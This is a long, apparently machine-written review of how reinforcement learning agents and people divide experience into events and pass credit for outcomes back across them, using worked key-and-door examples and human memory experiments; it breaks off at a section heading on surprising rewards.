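# Event segmentation and credit assignment across episodic memories: can learned systems pass value back through chunks of experience?

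## What it means to pass value back through events

People take in a continuous stream of sights and sounds but remember it in pieces, such as the drive to work, the meeting and the lunch afterwards. Psychologists call each piece an event, a stretch of experience that someone treats as one unit. The point where one event ends and the next begins is an event boundary, and dividing the stream into events is event segmentation. Events can contain smaller events. Baking a cake includes mixing, pouring and waiting, which a closer observer could divide again.

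People can also connect events that are far apart in time. A cook who takes a flat cake out of the oven may remember that the phone rang while she was measuring the dry ingredients, and realise that she never added the baking powder. She connects the outcome directly to that earlier event, without reasoning through the forty minutes in between. She then thinks worse of what she did then and does it differently next time.

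In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards by trial and error, her problem is called credit assignment. It means working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later outcome. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, who observed that every success at the end of a long task rests on a vast number of earlier decisions. The standard methods pass credit backward one moment at a time. The cook would pass it from one event to an earlier event and skip most of what lay between. Whether a learning system can do that is a question for psychology and neuroscience as well as computer science, and the three fields use some of the same words for different things.

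### Training episodes, events and episodic memories

The most confusing term is "episode." In reinforcement learning, a training episode is one run of a task from start to finish, such as a single game of chess. The environment then resets and another run begins. In *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) treat each run as independent of the others, apart from what the program has learned in the meantime. The task's designer decides where a training episode starts and stops, whereas event boundaries depend on how the person or system having the experience divides it up. One training episode may contain many events.

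Credit should stop at the end of a training episode but cross the boundaries between events within it. *rl-triton* (2026), a package of fast code for credit calculations on graphics processors, multiplies everything accumulated from later steps by zero at the last step of an episode, so that a win in the second game adds no credit to the moves of the first. Doing the same at an event boundary would be a mistake. The flat cake came from a slip several events earlier, and the blame has to cross every boundary in between to reach it.

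Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, point out that a reset can break the link between an action and its consequences by refilling a resource that the program had used up or undoing damage that it had done. They want researchers to test learning systems over one uninterrupted lifetime, with no outside signal to mark where one task ends and another begins. Their argument bears directly on claims about event segmentation, because a system has not found the boundaries itself if the designer marked them.

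An episodic memory is a store of records of particular past experiences, from which a person or program can retrieve one at a time. Remembering last Tuesday's cake draws on episodic memory, while knowing that cakes need baking powder does not. The store can outlast a training episode, as it does in *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026), a study of agents built on language models in which the environment resets between episodes but the memory persists. A record does not have to correspond to one event. The program that Hung and colleagues built writes a new record at every time step, fifteen times a second, and never groups the records into larger units.

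### Value, and how it moves

A reinforcement learning program is usually called an agent. At each time step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and sometimes receives a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the training episode. Value is the return the agent can expect, on average, given how it behaves. A value can belong to a state (the situation the agent is in), to an action taken in that state or, in some systems, to a stored memory.

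Most agents give distant rewards less weight. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step until it arrives. With γ at 0.9, ten points two steps away count as 8.1. Discounting makes learning steadier, because returns that include all distant rewards vary a great deal from run to run, but it also shrinks the influence of late rewards.

An agent could learn values by waiting for each run to end and noting the return. It can also learn sooner, by bootstrapping, which means updating one estimate from another instead of waiting for the final outcome. A chess player does something similar when her position collapses after an exchange and she at once thinks less of the position before it, though she has not yet lost. The quantity that drives this kind of learning is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

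δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the agent's estimated value for the state it is leaving, r is the reward it receives for the transition, and V(s′) is its estimate for the state it enters. Suppose V(s) is 4, r is 1, V(s′) is 6, and γ is 0.9. The TD error is then 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 2.4. The old state was better than predicted, so the agent raises its estimate of that state, and no other, by a fraction of 2.4. The estimate for the preceding state can change only when the agent visits that state again, so information about a reward moves back one step at a time.

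An eligibility trace speeds this up. The agent keeps a number for each recent state or action, raises it at each visit and lets it fade afterwards. When a TD error occurs, the agent updates all of those states or actions at once, each in proportion to its current number. The lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* aptly describe the idea as "a short-term, fading memory". Unlike an episodic memory, the trace reflects only how recently and how often the agent visited a state or took an action. It does not record what happened there, and the agent cannot search it.

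### A key, some apples and a door

A task from a preprint by Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) illustrates the difficulty. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world starts in a room that contains a key, then collects apples in a field, and finally reaches a corridor with a locked door, which opens only if the agent touched the key. The key phase lasts 5 seconds and the apple phase 30, at 15 steps a second, so the agent reaches the door phase at about step 526. Touching the key earns no reward. Each apple is worth 5 points and the field holds 36 on average, so a thorough agent collects about 180 points there, compared with 10 for the prize behind the door. The reward from which the agent should learn to touch the key therefore comes hundreds of steps later and is small compared with the unrelated total from the apples.

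From here on, the example uses round numbers. The agent picks up the key at step 20, collects unrelated apples in three successive rooms, and opens a door worth 10 points at step 520. The run is one training episode and divides naturally into five events.

| Event | Steps | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–20 | Finds and picks up the key | None |
| 2 | 21–180 | Collects apples in the first room | 5 points an apple |
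| 3 | 181–340 | Collects apples in the second room | 5 points an apple |
| 4 | 341–500 | Collects apples in the third room | 5 points an apple |
| 5 | 501–520 | Walks to the door and opens it | 10 points |

If credit for the door passes back one step at a time, it has to travel through 500 steps to reach the key. If it passes back one event at a time, it could take four links, from the door through the three apple rooms to the key. It could also jump straight to the key, if something at the door reminds the agent of the key event and the agent revises that event's value directly. The cook's reasoning about the baking powder was a jump. The chain and the jump both pass value back through events, but the chain needs a value for every event along it, while the jump needs a way to pick out the right event.

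The episode could reasonably be divided into more or fewer than five events, but the choice affects learning. Someone watching the agent might well treat all the apple collecting as one event, and someone watching closely might count each apple. If the agent groups the key with the first apple room, the credit goes to a stretch of 180 steps, nearly all of them spent collecting apples, and the agent learns little about which of its actions opened the door. If it divides the episode too finely, it again has to move credit almost step by step.

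The task also shows how value differs from credit. Without discounting, and ignoring the apples' own points, every moment between picking up the key and opening the door has a value of 10, because the agent will receive 10 points at the door. Collecting apples does not contribute to those points. The credit for picking up the key is the difference between the 10 points the agent gets at the door with the key and the zero it gets without it. An agent may therefore assign high values to the right stretch of time without identifying which action mattered. Pignatelli and colleagues find that researchers mostly use values as a proxy for an action's influence on the outcome, and that the literature has not settled how to distinguish credit from a general measure of influence.

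### Three separate abilities

An agent that learned to fetch the key by way of events would need three abilities. The first is segmentation, which means finding the boundaries between events itself, so that picking up the key closes one event and the apples open another. The second is retrieval, which means storing the events and recalling the right one at the door. The third is revaluation, which means changing the value of that earlier event because of the later outcome, so that the agent heads for the key in the next training episode. Hung and colleagues base their method on similar principles: agents must store memories of events, find the ones that help to predict reward, and revalue them. Their list omits segmentation, and their agent works without it. When a memory search at the door focuses on the early part of the run, the agent sends value back to individual time steps, in proportion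 to how strongly the search focused on each one.

So revaluation can work without segmentation. A program could also segment a film by marking every scene change, without storing the scenes or assigning them values.

An agent can retrieve a distant memory without passing value back to it, and this is the case that most often misleads. Hung and colleagues also set their agent a matching task, in which it sees a coloured square, collects apples for 30 seconds and then must pick the same colour from a line of four. The agent has to remember the square throughout the delay, but it doesn't need to credit any distant action, because it saw the square without doing anything and the reward comes moments after the choice. An agent with a discount factor of 0.96, which in practice looks ahead less than two seconds, solved the task. In the key-and-door task, by contrast, the best action at the door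 is to walk forward whatever the agent remembers, and the difficulty lies entirely in learning that the key was worth picking up.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, gave memory and credit assignment separate mathematical definitions and tested each on its own. Their agents used transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. The agents could act on something they had observed 1,500 steps earlier, but they failed to credit an action across 250 steps. A network's good score on a memory test is therefore weak evidence that it can assign credit.

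*Uni-Mem* (2026) trains a language-model agent to manage its own memory and assigns rewards to the events responsible for a right or wrong answer. A wrong answer may mean either that the agent never stored the information or that it stored the information but did not find it, and the method has to allow for both. In the key-and-door task, both failures would look the same from outside, because in each case the agent would stand at a locked door and learn nothing about the key.

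Showing each ability in a different system does not show that the abilities work together. Meinert and colleagues make this point about long-lived agents. They list ten properties that such an agent should have, including lasting memory combined with credit assignment over long delays, and they know of no published evaluation in which a single agent has all ten. Similarly, if three separate systems succeeded at segmentation, retrieval and revaluation, it would still be unclear whether the boundaries one system finds would help another system's memory.

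The evidence on these abilities comes from different kinds of research. Mathematical analysis can establish how much credit survives a given delay under stated assumptions, but not whether a brain or a program meets them. Experiments on people can reveal where they place boundaries and, if the experimenter moves a boundary and holds everything else fixed, how that affects their memory or choices. They don't reveal the mechanism. Brain recordings come closer to it but mostly yield associations. *The Metastable Mind* (2026), a review, reports that activity in the hippocampus, a region central to forming new memories, rises at event boundaries, and that stronger activity there goes with better memory. That fits the idea that the brain stores an event as it ends, but it doesn't show whether any value is passed back. Tests of neural networks can isolate one ability because the experimenter controls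 the length of the delay, though the results hold only for the networks tested. With a simulated agent, researchers can delete a component and see whether the agent still fetches the key. This is good evidence of cause, but the researchers designed the simulated world to require that component. Language-model agents face tasks nearer to everyday ones, but they bring much knowledge from earlier training, so such an agent might pick up the key simply because it already knows that keys open doors.

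## Theory: why credit fades with delay, and what grouping steps into events changes

In the key-and-door example, 500 steps separate the key from the 10 points at the door. Discounting shrinks the value of those points at every step, ordinary learning passes that value back only one step per training episode, and the apples in between add random variation that hides it. Grouping steps into events passes the value back faster. It doesn't change the discounting unless the agent's designer also changes the quantity the agent maximises, and it helps with the random variation only under certain conditions.

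### What the door is worth at the key

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, of its undiscounted value. The door's 10 points are therefore worth about 0.07 at the key, while an apple on the next step is worth 4.95, about 75 times as much. Hung and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a discount factor of γ cuts a reward to about 37 per cent (1/e) of its value over 1/(1 − γ) steps. For 0.99 that is 100 steps, and the key is five times that far from the door.

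A discount factor closer to 1 would preserve more of the reward's value, but it usually makes learning less stable. At 0.999, the door would be worth about 6.1 at the key. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) shows this conflict in tasks of up to 2,000 steps, where the goal was to maximize the undiscounted total. At 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away shrinks to about 0.00004 of its value. Yet among agents trained with factors of 0.99, 0.9975 and 1, the lower factors produced better final undiscounted scores on all three tasks.

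Now suppose the agent discounts by 0.9 at each event boundary and not at all in between. Four boundaries separate the key from the door, so the door is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6 at the key. This comparison overstates the benefit of events, because the whole gain comes from discounting less. An agent that discounted by about 0.99916 at each of the 500 steps would also value the key at 6.6.

### How long value takes to reach the key

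Suppose an agent's value estimates all start at zero, leaving aside the apples' points for now. With one-step learning, each training episode in which the agent opens the door moves value back by one state, so the estimate at the key doesn't change until about the 500th such episode. If the agent instead updates event by event, the door event gains value in the first successful episode, the third apple room in the second, and the key event in the fifth.

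Those are minimums, because an agent normally corrects each estimate by only a small fraction of the error, called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate at the key gets about halfway to its final value after roughly 5,000 successful episodes, compared with about 50 for the chain of events. An agent that picks up the key only by chance also has few successes to learn from.

An eligibility trace lets credit reach the key sooner, but only if the trace hardly fades. At each step the agent multiplies the trace by γ and by λ (lambda), a number the designer sets between 0 and 1. With λ at 1, a single success can change the estimate at the key. With λ at 0.9 and γ at 0.99, the trace has shrunk to about 10⁻²⁵ by the time the agent reaches the door. Even with no discounting, a λ of 0.99 leaves less than 1 per cent of the trace. But at λ = 1 the agent learns from the complete return,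 including all the random variation in reward from the apples.

In a backward sweep, the agent stores the run and then updates its states from last to first, so that each update uses an estimate the sweep has just improved. With a learning rate of 1, one sweep carries value back to the key. At 0.1, the first sweep passes on only a tenth at each step, and the key's value takes about 4,500 sweeps to reach half its final level, only slightly fewer than the 5,000 episodes ordinary learning needs. But the agent can repeat the sweeps on stored data without opening the door again. The risk is that the values it learns reflect chance events in that one run.

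*Transitive RL* (2025) shortens the path credit travels by joining two neighbouring stretches of equal length into one twice as long. Repeated doubling would cover 500 steps in nine rounds. The method suits goal-reaching tasks because the shortest route from A to C is never longer than the route through B, and the agent can build long distances from short ones.

Shorter chains also accumulate less error. Because TD updates bootstrap, mistakes pass backward along with the value. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compared one-step with multi-step updates in agents trained on a fixed set of recorded data. The one-step values drifted further from the true ones, and larger networks and lower learning rates helped little, if at all. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) reports that accumulated error grows with 1/(1 − γ) for one-step updates and with 1/(1 − γʰ) for updates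 that span h steps. At γ = 0.99, the first expression equals 100, and the second equals about 1.25 when one update spans a 160-step apple room.

### Why the apples drown out the key

Many agents learn a policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action, by adjusting its parameters θ directly. If a good return follows an action, the update makes that action more likely. Hung and colleagues work out how well this method teaches an agent what to do in the key room.

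Write *g* for the change in θ that would make the actions just taken in the key room more likely. Write *A* for the total from the apples and *D* for the reward at the door, both measured as deviations from their averages. The update after one training episode is then

Δθ = g(A + D)

What the agent does in the key room has almost no effect on the apples, so *gA* averages out to zero over many episodes. The average update is E[gD], where E stands for the average, and its squared length is the signal. In any single episode *gA* is rarely zero, and it adds Var(A) × E[‖g‖²] to the variance of the update, Var(A) being the variance of the apple total. The signal-to-noise ratio is approximately

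SNR ≈ ‖E[gD]‖² / (Var(A) · E[‖g‖²] + variance of the update without apples)

In their task the apple total has a variance of 630, or a standard deviation of about 25 points, compared with a prize of 10. Three such rooms give a variance of 1,890. Suppose the key room is reduced to one choice that the agent makes at even odds, with a single parameter for the log-odds of taking the key. Then *g* is +½ when the agent takes the key and −½ when it doesn't, *D* is +5 or −5, and *gD* is always 2.5. The signal is 2.5² = 6.25 and the noise is 1,890 × ¼, or about 470, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.013.

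Averaging over S independent training episodes multiplies the ratio by S, so this agent needs about 76 episodes before the signal even equals the noise. If it takes the key in only one episode in a hundred, as an untrained agent might, it needs about 2,000.

The researchers tested the prediction by changing only the variance of the apple reward. In one version of the apple field, each apple gave r points with probability 1/r and otherwise nothing, so the average total stayed at 36 while the variance rose with r. Agents with a simple recurrent network, no separate memory store and no discounting learned to fetch the key when the variance was low, and did steadily worse as it rose. Because the delay and the average reward stayed the same, the delay can't explain the failure at high variance.

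Discounting is the usual way to reduce variance, but here it lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. At γ = 0.99, if the apples' variation is spread evenly over the three rooms, the noise falls about tenfold because most of the apples are far from the key. The signal falls by a factor of about 23,000 because the door is even further away, so the ratio becomes about 2,400 times worse.

Events don't reduce the noise by themselves either. The apples have a variance of 1,890 however one divides the time, and an agent that adds up the rewards in each room and passes the sum back has the same noise as before. Bootstrapping at the boundaries does help. If the agent updates the key event from its learned estimate for the start of the first apple room, this run's luck with the apples never reaches the key. That estimate must differ according to whether the agent has the key, though, so the agent has to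 keep track of the key across every boundary. (Temporal Value Transport, the method that Hung and colleagues propose, avoids the apples by sending value straight from the door to memories of the key room.)

### Options: a chunk still costs its full length

The standard theory of chunks in reinforcement learning comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). Its unit is the option, a course of action that lasts a variable number of steps. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. For example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open.

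An option is a way of behaving that the agent can choose again, whereas an event is a stretch of experience that the agent may not have chosen. But each use of an option produces a stretch of experience with a clear beginning and end, so the mathematics of options also applies to events.

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a Markov decision process, in which every action takes one step and the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a semi-Markov decision process an action can take any length of time. Sutton and colleagues prove that a Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each of which the agent runs to its end, is a semi-Markov decision process. Existing learning rules then apply to options with one change. When option *o*, begun in state *s*, ends in state *s′* after *k* steps, the agent updates its value by

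Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here Q(s, o) is the value of choosing *o* in *s*, α is the learning rate, *r* is the discounted reward collected on the way, and the maximum runs over the options *o′* available in *s′*. The most important term is γᵏ, which discounts for every step inside the chunk even though the agent makes only one update for the whole chunk. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same equation.

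In the key-and-door example, each 160-step apple room multiplies the value by 0.99¹⁶⁰, about 0.20, and the 20 steps to the door multiply it by 0.82. The product is again 0.0066, so the key receives the same value of 0.07, but through four links instead of 500. Sutton and colleagues note that, in general, adding options leaves the optimal values unchanged, because an agent can ultimately do just as well with single actions.

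| How value travels | Discounting | Value of the door at the key | Fewest successful training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 0.99 a step | 0.07 | About 500 |
| Step by step | 0.99916 a step | 6.6 | About 500 |
| Trace with λ = 1, or one backward sweep at learning rate 1 | 0.99 a step | 0.07 | 1 |
| Event by event | 0.99 a step | 0.07 | 5 |
| Event by event | 0.9 a boundary | 6.6 | 5 |

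Grouping steps can save a lot of time. Sutton and colleagues built a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, and gave a planning program either single moves or ready-made options for walking to a hallway. Correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per round of planning with single moves, but by a room at a time with the hallway options, so every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes the same benefit as reducing hundreds of steps to a handful of decisions.

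Removing the discounting as well requires changing the objective. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data. The starting point was an agent with one policy that picks intermediate goals and another that carries them out. It succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time on many of eight maze tasks, but about 90 per cent of the time when given ideal intermediate goals. The problem was the values used to pick those goals. On routes of 250 to 2,000 steps, the agent often gave a state nearer the final goal a lower value than one further away.

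Their remedy treats *n* consecutive recorded actions as one option, charges a penalty of one point for the whole option instead of one per step, and discounts by γ once instead of by γⁿ. A goal that was *d* steps away is now about *d*/*n* options away. The new values had much lower errors over long distances, and the agent solved mazes that the original could not. Because the remedy both shortens the chain of updates and lightens the discounting, the improvement doesn't show which of the two mattered.

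Discounting by events also has a drawback that discounting by steps avoids, because the value of the key depends on where the boundaries fall. If the agent treats all three apple rooms as one event, only two boundaries remain and the door is worth 8.1 at the key. If it treats each of about 108 apples as an event, the door is worth about 0.0001. An agent that draws its own boundaries could therefore raise its values by drawing fewer of them. It would also have no reason to prefer a short event to a long one with the same result. Ahn and colleagues avoid the first problem by fixing *n* in advance, so their boundaries fall at set intervals regardless of what happens in the maze.

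### Letting prediction set the boundaries

*Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh, Young and colleagues, 2024) uses the agent's own predictions to decide where chunks end. The idea comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s on compressing sequences with two networks. The lower network predicted the next item in a sequence and passed the upper network only the items it got wrong. Suppose a sequence starts with *a* or *b*, continues with a long fixed string, and ends in 0 or 1 depending on how it started. The lower network soon learns the string, so the upper network sees the first item right next to the last.

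Their method, Chunked-TD, applies this to value. The agent learns a model that predicts the next state, and uses the model's confidence in place of a fixed λ:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γ[λₜ₊₁Gₜ₊₁ + (1 − λₜ₊₁)V(Sₜ₊₁)], with λₜ₊₁ = P̂(xₜ₊₂ | xₜ₊₁)

Gₜ is the target toward which the agent moves its estimate for the state at time *t*, *R* is the reward, and P̂ is the probability that the model gave to what happened next (*x* is a state together with its reward). When P̂ is 1, the agent passes the later outcome back as if the state in between were not there, and when P̂ is near 0, it uses its own estimate V instead. Steps that the model gave a low probability therefore act as soft boundaries, though nobody marks them. Because the model never supplies a value, a bad model only slows learning to the one-step pace.

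Little credit crosses a long delay directly unless the model predicts each transition almost perfectly. If it gives each of 500 transitions a probability of 0.99, less than 1 per cent of the credit passes straight through to the key. At 0.999, about 61 per cent does. Ordinary discounting reduces the credit further.

In the first of three small problems used to test Chunked-TD, one of ten actions led down a 20-step chain to a guaranteed reward of 0.01. The other nine led to a shared state, then to one of 101 rewards between −1 and 1 that averaged zero. An agent that waited for the final return failed because it estimated the nine actions' values separately, and a few lucky draws made one of them look better than 0.01. A one-step agent pooled the nine correctly but was slow to pass the small reward back along the chain. Chunked-TD skipped along the chain, bootstrapped at the branching point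 and quickly found the best action.

The second problem lasted 200 steps. The first action decided whether the agent got a small bonus at the end, and random amounts of charge at ten points along the way also changed the final reward. Chunked-TD made the fewest wrong first choices across several learning rates, while agents with a fixed λ did well in some trials and badly in others.

The third was a 100-step version of the key and door, with four on/off signals that flipped at random at every step and gave small rewards. Part of the state was always unpredictable, so the plain method had nothing to compress. It missed the treasure in an average of 2,285 out of 5,000 training episodes, no better than one-step learning with 1,881, and the results varied enormously from trial to trial. Ramesh and colleagues split the reward by source and had the agent learn a separate value, with its own λ,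 for each part. The misses fell to 669. That is about as low as the test allows, because an agent that had the right answer from the start would still miss about 670 times if the rate of random exploration fell evenly over the first 500 episodes.

So the method can solve the key-and-door task almost perfectly once the researchers have separated the apples from the door for it. The agents in these tests kept their values in tables, with one entry per state and action. The experiments don't test whether an agent with a large neural network could find such a split by itself.

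### Are causal chains short when counted in events?

All this assumes that an outcome and its cause are close together when distance is measured in events. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, argue that they usually are. They distinguish segmenting by the clock, with boundaries at equal intervals, from segmenting by events, with boundaries that depend on what is happening. A new route to work feels longer than a familiar one, possibly because people judge time partly by the number of novel events, and a familiar route has few.

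Goyal and Bengio note that people can hold only a few things in conscious thought at once, so they cannot reason through a long chain of events, yet they connect causes and outcomes that lie far apart in time. They conclude that people plausibly rely on a regularity: the dependencies that matter form short chains, even when the links span long periods. They measure length by depth, the longest path of direct dependencies between events. They cite their own earlier work, in which building this assumption into neural networks did more than any other ingredient to relieve vanishing gradients, the shrinking of a network's learning signal as it passes back through many steps.

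This is a reasonable design principle but weak evidence about the world, because people with a small working memory would notice short causal chains and miss long ones whether or not long ones were common. The key-and-door task fits the hypothesis well, since the chain from key to door has a single link. So does a longer task from Hung and colleagues, in which a key opens a door that hides a coloured square, and the agent must match the colour later. That task has five phases, but its chain has two links. A mathematical proof in which each lemma uses the previous one fits badly, because its chain is as long as the proof.

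Depth also doesn't measure how many events contribute directly to a reward. In the 200-step problem of Ramesh and colleagues, the first action and ten separate charges all directly affect the final reward, so the depth is one but there are eleven contributors. An agent that recalls one or two past events at the end would miss most of them. Depth depends on the segmentation too, because if a whole training episode counts as one event, there is no chain left to count.

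### What goes wrong inside and between chunks

The agent gives the key event one value. If the event lasts 20 steps and the agent has six actions to choose from at each step, as it did in the original task, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible sequences of actions. A high value shows that the sequence went well, but not at which step the agent touched the key. To find that step, the agent would have to compare many versions of the event, or learn values for single steps as well.

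*Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) explains that adding the rewards over *n* steps to a correct estimate of what follows gives, on average, the right value for the whole sequence of *n* actions. This is generally the wrong value for the first action alone, because the other actions came from whatever policy was acting at the time. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) finds a related problem with fixed-length chunks, which stabilize learning over long distances but obscure critical decisions over short ones. Its method lets the length vary.

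When a chunk is a fixed sequence of actions, the agent also cannot react halfway through. Song and colleagues show that the best value reachable with such chunks is never higher than with single steps, and can be lower when chance affects outcomes. In a small grid world with noisy updates, their one-step learner had large errors far from the goal because it passed value back slowly. The chunked learner spread value quickly but settled on wrong values for some states in the middle. Their solution trains both and pulls the one-step estimates toward the chunked ones. On long tasks, it often beat either method alone. They prove in general that the combination has a tighter error bound than chunks alone, but their proof that it also has a tighter bound than one-step learning requires an extra condition.

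Badly placed boundaries can leave an agent worse off than having none. Sutton and colleagues moved the goal in their four-room grid from a hallway to the middle of a room. A program that planned only with the hallway options could never solve the task, because every option ended in a hallway. An agent that learned by trial and error with only those options reached the goal much sooner at first, but did worse in the long run than agents that also had single moves, since it could reach the goal only by chance while walking between hallways. Adding the single moves back fixed the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same warning about poor subgoals and unstable stopping conditions.

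Chunk values also go out of date, because they depend on the policy that produced them. Suppose early in training the agent picks up the key but then walks through the door in only one episode out of ten. Without discounting, the value of the door reward at the key event is then 1. After the agent learns to walk to the door every time, the correct value is 10, but a stored value stays at 1 until something updates it. Song and colleagues describe the same bias in multi-step updates whenever the policy that collected the data differs from the one the agent is learning. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) proves that when chunks are fixed action sequences, the policy learned from their values can be arbitrarily bad if the recorded data meet only a weak condition. That condition concerns how closely the data match what happens when the agent plays a sequence through without reacting.

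Options suffer less from this, because an option's policy can respond to each new state. Sutton and colleagues also let the agent compare, at every step, the value of continuing the current option with the value of stopping and choosing again, and switch if stopping is better. The agent therefore needs values for the states in the middle of a chunk as well as at its ends.

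## Experiments on how people divide experience into events

In the calculations so far, the value of the key depended on where a designer, or an agent using its predictions, placed the event boundaries. People divide their own experience into events, and psychologists have studied how they do it since the 1970s, mostly by asking them to mark boundaries and by testing what they remember on either side of one.

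### Marking boundaries in films

In the standard method, people watch a film of an everyday activity and mark each moment that feels to them like an event boundary. *Structured Event Memory* (Franklin, Norman and colleagues, 2020) takes its test data from three of these films, each shot from a single fixed camera without cuts. In a film of someone washing dishes, the most often marked boundary is at 34 seconds, when the actor approaches the sink, and 43.8 per cent of viewers marked it within the same second. About 29 per cent marked the moment when the actor opens the dishwasher, and 27 per cent the moment when the water goes on.

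Viewers agree about the main boundaries far more than expected by chance, but they differ about many of the rest. The second-by-second correlation between one viewer's marks and those of the whole group averaged 0.29. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* used four films that 30 people had divided into events averaging 21 seconds. It puts the usual reliability of such judgments at about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. A boundary is therefore better described by the share of people who mark it than as simply present or absent.

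Franklin and colleagues also note that people who segment films well tend to remember them better. This is a correlation, and it might arise because attentive viewers do well at both.

### Event segmentation theory

Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues proposed the leading explanation, event segmentation theory, in 2007. Suppose a viewer watches a host serve coffee. She holds a model of the current event in working memory, the small store of information a person can keep in mind at once. The model combines what she sees with what she knows about serving coffee, and she uses it to predict the next few moments, such as the guest reaching for the cup. She keeps the model while her predictions hold. Once the guest has the cup and walks off to the window, the model no longer helps, and her predictions start to fail. When the errors pass a threshold, she replaces the model with a new one and experiences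 the change as an event boundary.

In this theory, prediction error is the difference between what a viewer expected to perceive and what she perceived. Unlike the TD error, it doesn't involve reward, and it is closer to the failed predictions that mark soft boundaries in Chunked-TD.

People predict less well across an event boundary than within an event, as the theory requires. In 2007 Reynolds, Zacks and Braver gave a neural network recordings of short actions, such as chopping wood, that tracked 18 points on a moving body three times a second. The network's prediction errors rose when one action ended and the next began. This shows that errors carry enough information to find boundaries, though people might find them some other way.

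In 2013, Schapiro and colleagues showed people sequences of pictures that fell into clusters, with many possible transitions within each cluster and few between clusters. Every possible transition was equally likely, so someone who knew the odds would find a crossing between clusters no more surprising than any other step. People still marked boundaries at the crossings, which seemed to count against the theory. Franklin and colleagues simulated a learner on the same sequences and found that surprise was higher at the crossings, because the learner had only approximated the odds. The experiment is therefore compatible with the theory if surprise is measured against the viewer's own expectations.

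### What boundaries do to memory

When people mark boundaries in a film, they show where they feel one. To find out what a boundary does, an experimenter has to add or remove one and keep everything else the same. *Event boundaries shape temporal organization of memory by resetting temporal context* (Pu, Kong and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments that did this, with 26 to 32 people in each. Participants saw lists of 36 grey pictures of objects, each inside a coloured frame, and then had to say which of two pictures had appeared more recently.

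In the first experiment, the frame changed colour after every six pictures in some lists and never changed in others. In the lists with colour changes, people ordered two pictures from the same event about 10 percentage points more accurately than two pictures from neighbouring events. Boundaries improved order memory within events and impaired it across them, each by roughly 5 points compared with pictures in the same positions in the lists without colour changes.

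The second experiment used events of four pictures. For pairs with one picture between them, the gap between same-event and cross-boundary pairs grew to about 22 points. People ordered cross-boundary pairs about 10 points better when three pictures separated them instead of one, but still about 12 points worse than same-event pairs separated by one picture, so the boundary mattered more than the extra distance.

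Order memory is best just after an event boundary and declines as the event goes on. In the third experiment, order memory was better for events of four pictures than for events of six only when the tested pictures were nearer the start of their events. This suggests that shorter events don't help simply because they hold fewer competing items. The fourth experiment kept the number of boundaries constant and rearranged events of three and six pictures, so that the same list position fell early in an event in one list and late in the other. Order memory was better for the early pairs, by about 3 points within events and 5 points across them.

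Pu and colleagues explain all of this with a model of temporal context, the slowly changing background of thoughts and surroundings that a person stores along with each item. The model represents context as a list of 100 numbers, *C*. Within an event it drifts a little at every step:

Cₜ = (1 − p)Cₜ₋₁ + p × noise

At a boundary it also moves part of the way back to the context at the start of the list, C₁:

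Cₜ = (1 − q)[(1 − p)Cₜ₋₁ + p × noise] + q C₁

To judge which of two pictures came later, the simulated person recalls both contexts and picks the picture whose context is less like the start. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.2, and with the noise averaged out, the overlap with the start falls from 1 at the first picture to about 0.90 at the sixth. The boundary then raises it to about 0.91 for the seventh, so the seventh picture seems slightly older than the sixth, and order memory is worse across the boundary. Because the overlap shrinks by 2 per cent of its current size at each step, it falls fastest just after a reset, when it is high, which makes pictures early in an event the easiest to order.

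The model accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in average scores across the four experiments. A rival model, in which context jumps at random at each boundary, fitted less well. But the evidence for the model comes from lists of unrelated pictures, in which only the colour of a frame marked the events.

Boundaries affect recall as well as memory for order. Franklin and colleagues review a study in which people carried objects through virtual rooms. People remembered the objects less well just after walking through a doorway than after covering the same distance inside a larger room. In later work, going back to the first room did not undo the loss. In another study, people read ten words, moved to a new spot, read ten more and then recalled as many as they could. They recalled more if the new spot was in a different room. So a boundary can make recent things harder to remember immediately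 afterward and still improve overall recall.

Heusser and colleagues found in 2018 that people formed stronger associations in memory for items shown at a boundary, but weaker links between the items on either side of it. Rouhani, Norman and colleagues (2020) described this as a trade-off in *Reward prediction errors create event boundaries in memory*, and looked for it when reward changed.

### Surprising rewards as boundaries

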